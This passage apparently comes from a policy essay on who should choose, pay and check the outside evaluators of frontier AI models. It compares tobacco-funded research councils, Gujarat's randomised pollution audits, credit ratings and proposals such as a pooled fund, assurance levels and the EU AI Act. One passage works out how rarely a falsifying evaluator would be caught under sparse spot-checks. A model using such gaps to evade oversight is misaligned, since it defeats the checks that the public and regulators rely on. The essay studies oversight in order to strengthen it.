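In 1954 American cigarette companies founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised the public that it would investigate smoking and health. Its structure somewhat resembled that of the Health Effects Institute, since a board of outside scientists chose most of its grants. But the tobacco companies were its only funders, no public body helped run it, and much of its money went to research on the general biology of disease instead of the effects of cigarettes. Industry lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects". A 1998 settlement with US states required the companies to close the council. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, partly through the council.

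Another tobacco-funded body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, ran two funding programmes. Independent scientists reviewed the proposals for one, and tobacco executives approved the projects in the other. Barnes and Bero, in *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest* (1996), found that the projects approved by executives were more likely to concern second-hand smoke and to support the industry's position. The same companies paid for both programmes through the same intermediary, so neither the money nor the intermediary can explain the difference. The executives may have picked projects they expected to favour the industry, without altering any results, but the effect on anyone relying on the published evidence is much the same.

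### Who chooses, dismisses, publishes and checks

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator or researcher | Can the industry drop them? | Who controls the findings | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Yes | The auditor reports to the regulator | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | No | The auditor reports to the regulator | Engineering colleges, without warning |
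| Health Effects Institute | A scientific committee | No, though sponsors can stop funding the institute | The institute publishes everything | A separate committee |
| Credit ratings | The issuer | Yes | The agency, after dealing with the issuer | A regulator, more closely since 2010 |
| US company audits | Independent directors of the company | Yes, through those directors | The auditor signs a public opinion | An oversight board |
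| Tobacco "special projects" | Industry lawyers | Yes | Largely the lawyers | Nobody independent |

Industry provides money in nearly every row of the table, in both the better and the worst arrangements. The clearest difference between them is whether the company under study can pick its evaluator and pick a different one next time. Checking the evaluator's work also seems to matter a great deal. Inspection appears to have improved American audits, although companies still hire and pay their auditors through their own directors. This is a rough guide based on a handful of famous cases, only one of which was a randomised experiment.

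Some of these safeguards would work less well for AI. In Gujarat, an audit team could visit up to 15 factories a year. If each factory had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have had a 96% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.8^15). At the same rate, an AI evaluator that falsified all three of its reports in a year would have only a 49% chance. With so few reports, someone would need to check all of them.

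AI evaluations are also harder to check than waste-pipe samples, which should give two laboratories similar readings. Two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. Paying evaluators a bonus for agreeing with a second team that checks their work might therefore teach them to guess that team's results. It would be safer for the second team to repeat the first team's tests exactly, which would catch invented or selectively reported results, and then run its own tests separately.

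### Proposals for AI

#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company, close to what the largest American companies pay for a financial audit. Four companies would together contribute $40 million to $200 million. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in six months. The levy would need a careful definition, because a company that rents its computing power has much less capital spending than one that builds its own data centres.

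This fund would be a good way to choose evaluators, provided that the companies don't control it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run it, with input from industry and civil society, a limit on how long an assessor can work with one company, and a protected channel for reporting interference. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, should convene the founding members and provide the initial money. The Council for Tobacco Research illustrates the risk of an intermediary that depends entirely on one industry's willingness to keep paying. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the accounting oversight board, would remove that weakness. The fund would still need some way to make companies give access to the assessors it chose.

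#### Audits and assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that outside auditors verify AI companies' safety claims using non-public information, and examine whole organisations as well as single models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
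- At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and considers risks across the company.
- Level 3 would go further in both respects but isn't yet feasible.
- At level 4, also not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Without these labels, a reader who sees "independently evaluated" on two system cards might not know that one evaluator spent a week prompting the finished model while the other spent three months reading internal records.

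The levels describe how much an auditor can verify, not who chose the auditor. A company could hand-pick a sympathetic firm for a level 2 audit and give it excellent access. Brundage and colleagues address this separately, proposing standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They are less definite about payment, saying that alternatives to dependence on the audited company need urgent exploration.

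Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Transluce or Apollo Research, which might gain work or influence if companies adopted the plan. They also know better than most what access an auditor needs. But it would be unwise for these organisations to design the body that audits the auditors without outsiders, particularly accountants who have seen such a body fail.

#### Government institutes

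Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI. An AI company can't replace their staff with more sympathetic evaluators, but it still controls their access to its models.

Governments also have interests. In July 2025 the British government signed a partnership with OpenAI that anticipated investment in Britain, while its institute was testing OpenAI's models. The same month, the Trump administration's AI plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in September CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but they suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI, just as a favourable trial suits a cereal maker. Readers therefore have the same reason to ask for a second team to check them.

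#### The EU and the American states

Koivula and Tlaie note that companies signing the European Union's code of practice agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks, with two main exceptions. A company can go without if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it looked early for suitable evaluators and couldn't find any. Because the company finds and appoints the evaluators, the code makes outside evaluation more common without changing who picks them.

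The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, goes further. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents aren't enough to judge whether it is complying or if there are signs of a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a company that refuses. This comes closer than anything else in force to Gujarat's random assignment, because the company neither picks the evaluator nor controls access. But the power is meant for particular investigations, and most models may never face one.

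American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Under California's approach, readers can usefully learn that a company had no outside evaluation, but a company willing to accept the damage to its reputation can continue without one.

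#### Amodei's outline and Sacks's objection

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a federal law based on five principles, including testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he also suggested that the government be able to block the training or release of a model. He argued that only a legal mandate could make every company comply. A mandate would remove one of the main weaknesses of today's evaluations, which is that a company can end them when it likes.

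Requiring evaluations by law doesn't make them accurate. Gujarat had required audits for over a decade when Duflo and colleagues found that many readings were false. Similarly, American financial rules had long required many investors to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers had to buy good ratings but could choose whom to buy them from. If Congress required AI audits and let companies hire any approved auditor, it would create a large market in which auditors might profit from leniency.

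David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the budget of a company that spends $50 billion a year on AI, but 10% for one that spends $50 million. Sacks also thinks such rules can't work for the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

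This is a fair objection to a flat requirement on every developer, but it is weaker against schemes that ask less of smaller companies. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a percentage levy like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would cost the smaller company $25,000. VandeHei and Allen also report safety advocates' reply that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them. If the advocates are right, someone will have to evaluate some small models, but their developers needn't pay for it.

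A different kind of capture seems more worrying. Large companies could help write the standards for auditors, supply most of the people who qualify, and then choose among them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay by asking whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Amodei may be entirely sincere, and a law can be good even if its author profits from it, but Anthropic's support for evaluators is a poor reason to let it help pick them.

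VandeHei and Allen found that nothing had become law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, and that AI companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass AI legislation, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

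### What it would cost to take the choice away

Random assignment needs several qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and only some of them can test for any particular danger. If four organisations could judge how much a model helps with biological weapons, and two were excluded because they had recently hired people from the company, the draw would be between the other two. It would still help somewhat, because neither could improve its chances of being picked by being lenient.

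Assigning a new evaluator every year would also waste expertise. METR took eleven weeks to study how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, even though it already knew the company, and a newcomer would need longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor has to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator could have a three-year term that the company can't end early, which would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can dismiss METR at any time. But three years is long enough for evaluators to become friends with the company's staff, which could bias their findings.

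Companies will object that they would have to show their secrets to people they didn't choose. This is a serious concern, since a leaked model could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a shortened report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one. A regulator with both versions could also judge whether each redaction protected a real secret, which the company now usually decides for itself, even when the evidence counts against it.

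Independent research can be slow. Six years after it was founded, the Health Effects Institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way. An AI model might be obsolete before an institute working at that speed had chosen a research team. Evaluators who already have access can work much faster. Amodei's proposed delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one would give them some time, and METR's eleven weeks would just fit within the 90 days. But a company would lose those weeks to any competitor the law didn't cover, and would press evaluators to finish early.

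Public money brings political pressure. Members of the Trump administration have attacked the movement that many of METR's donors belong to, and an official who shared their view could leave METR off a list of approved evaluators. A different government that wanted to regulate AI could favour alarming findings. The Health Effects Institute's structure gives some protection against both kinds of pressure, because neither the EPA nor the carmakers can choose the scientists, and neither supplies all the money.

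An AI version could get half its money from a levy on companies and half from the government, with a scientific committee assigning the evaluators. It might still be less balanced than the original. Carmakers hoped to hear that exhaust was fairly harmless, while the EPA had to protect people from it, so each had a reason to watch the other. An AI company that wants to release a model and a government that wants to stay ahead of China could both hope for a reassuring report.
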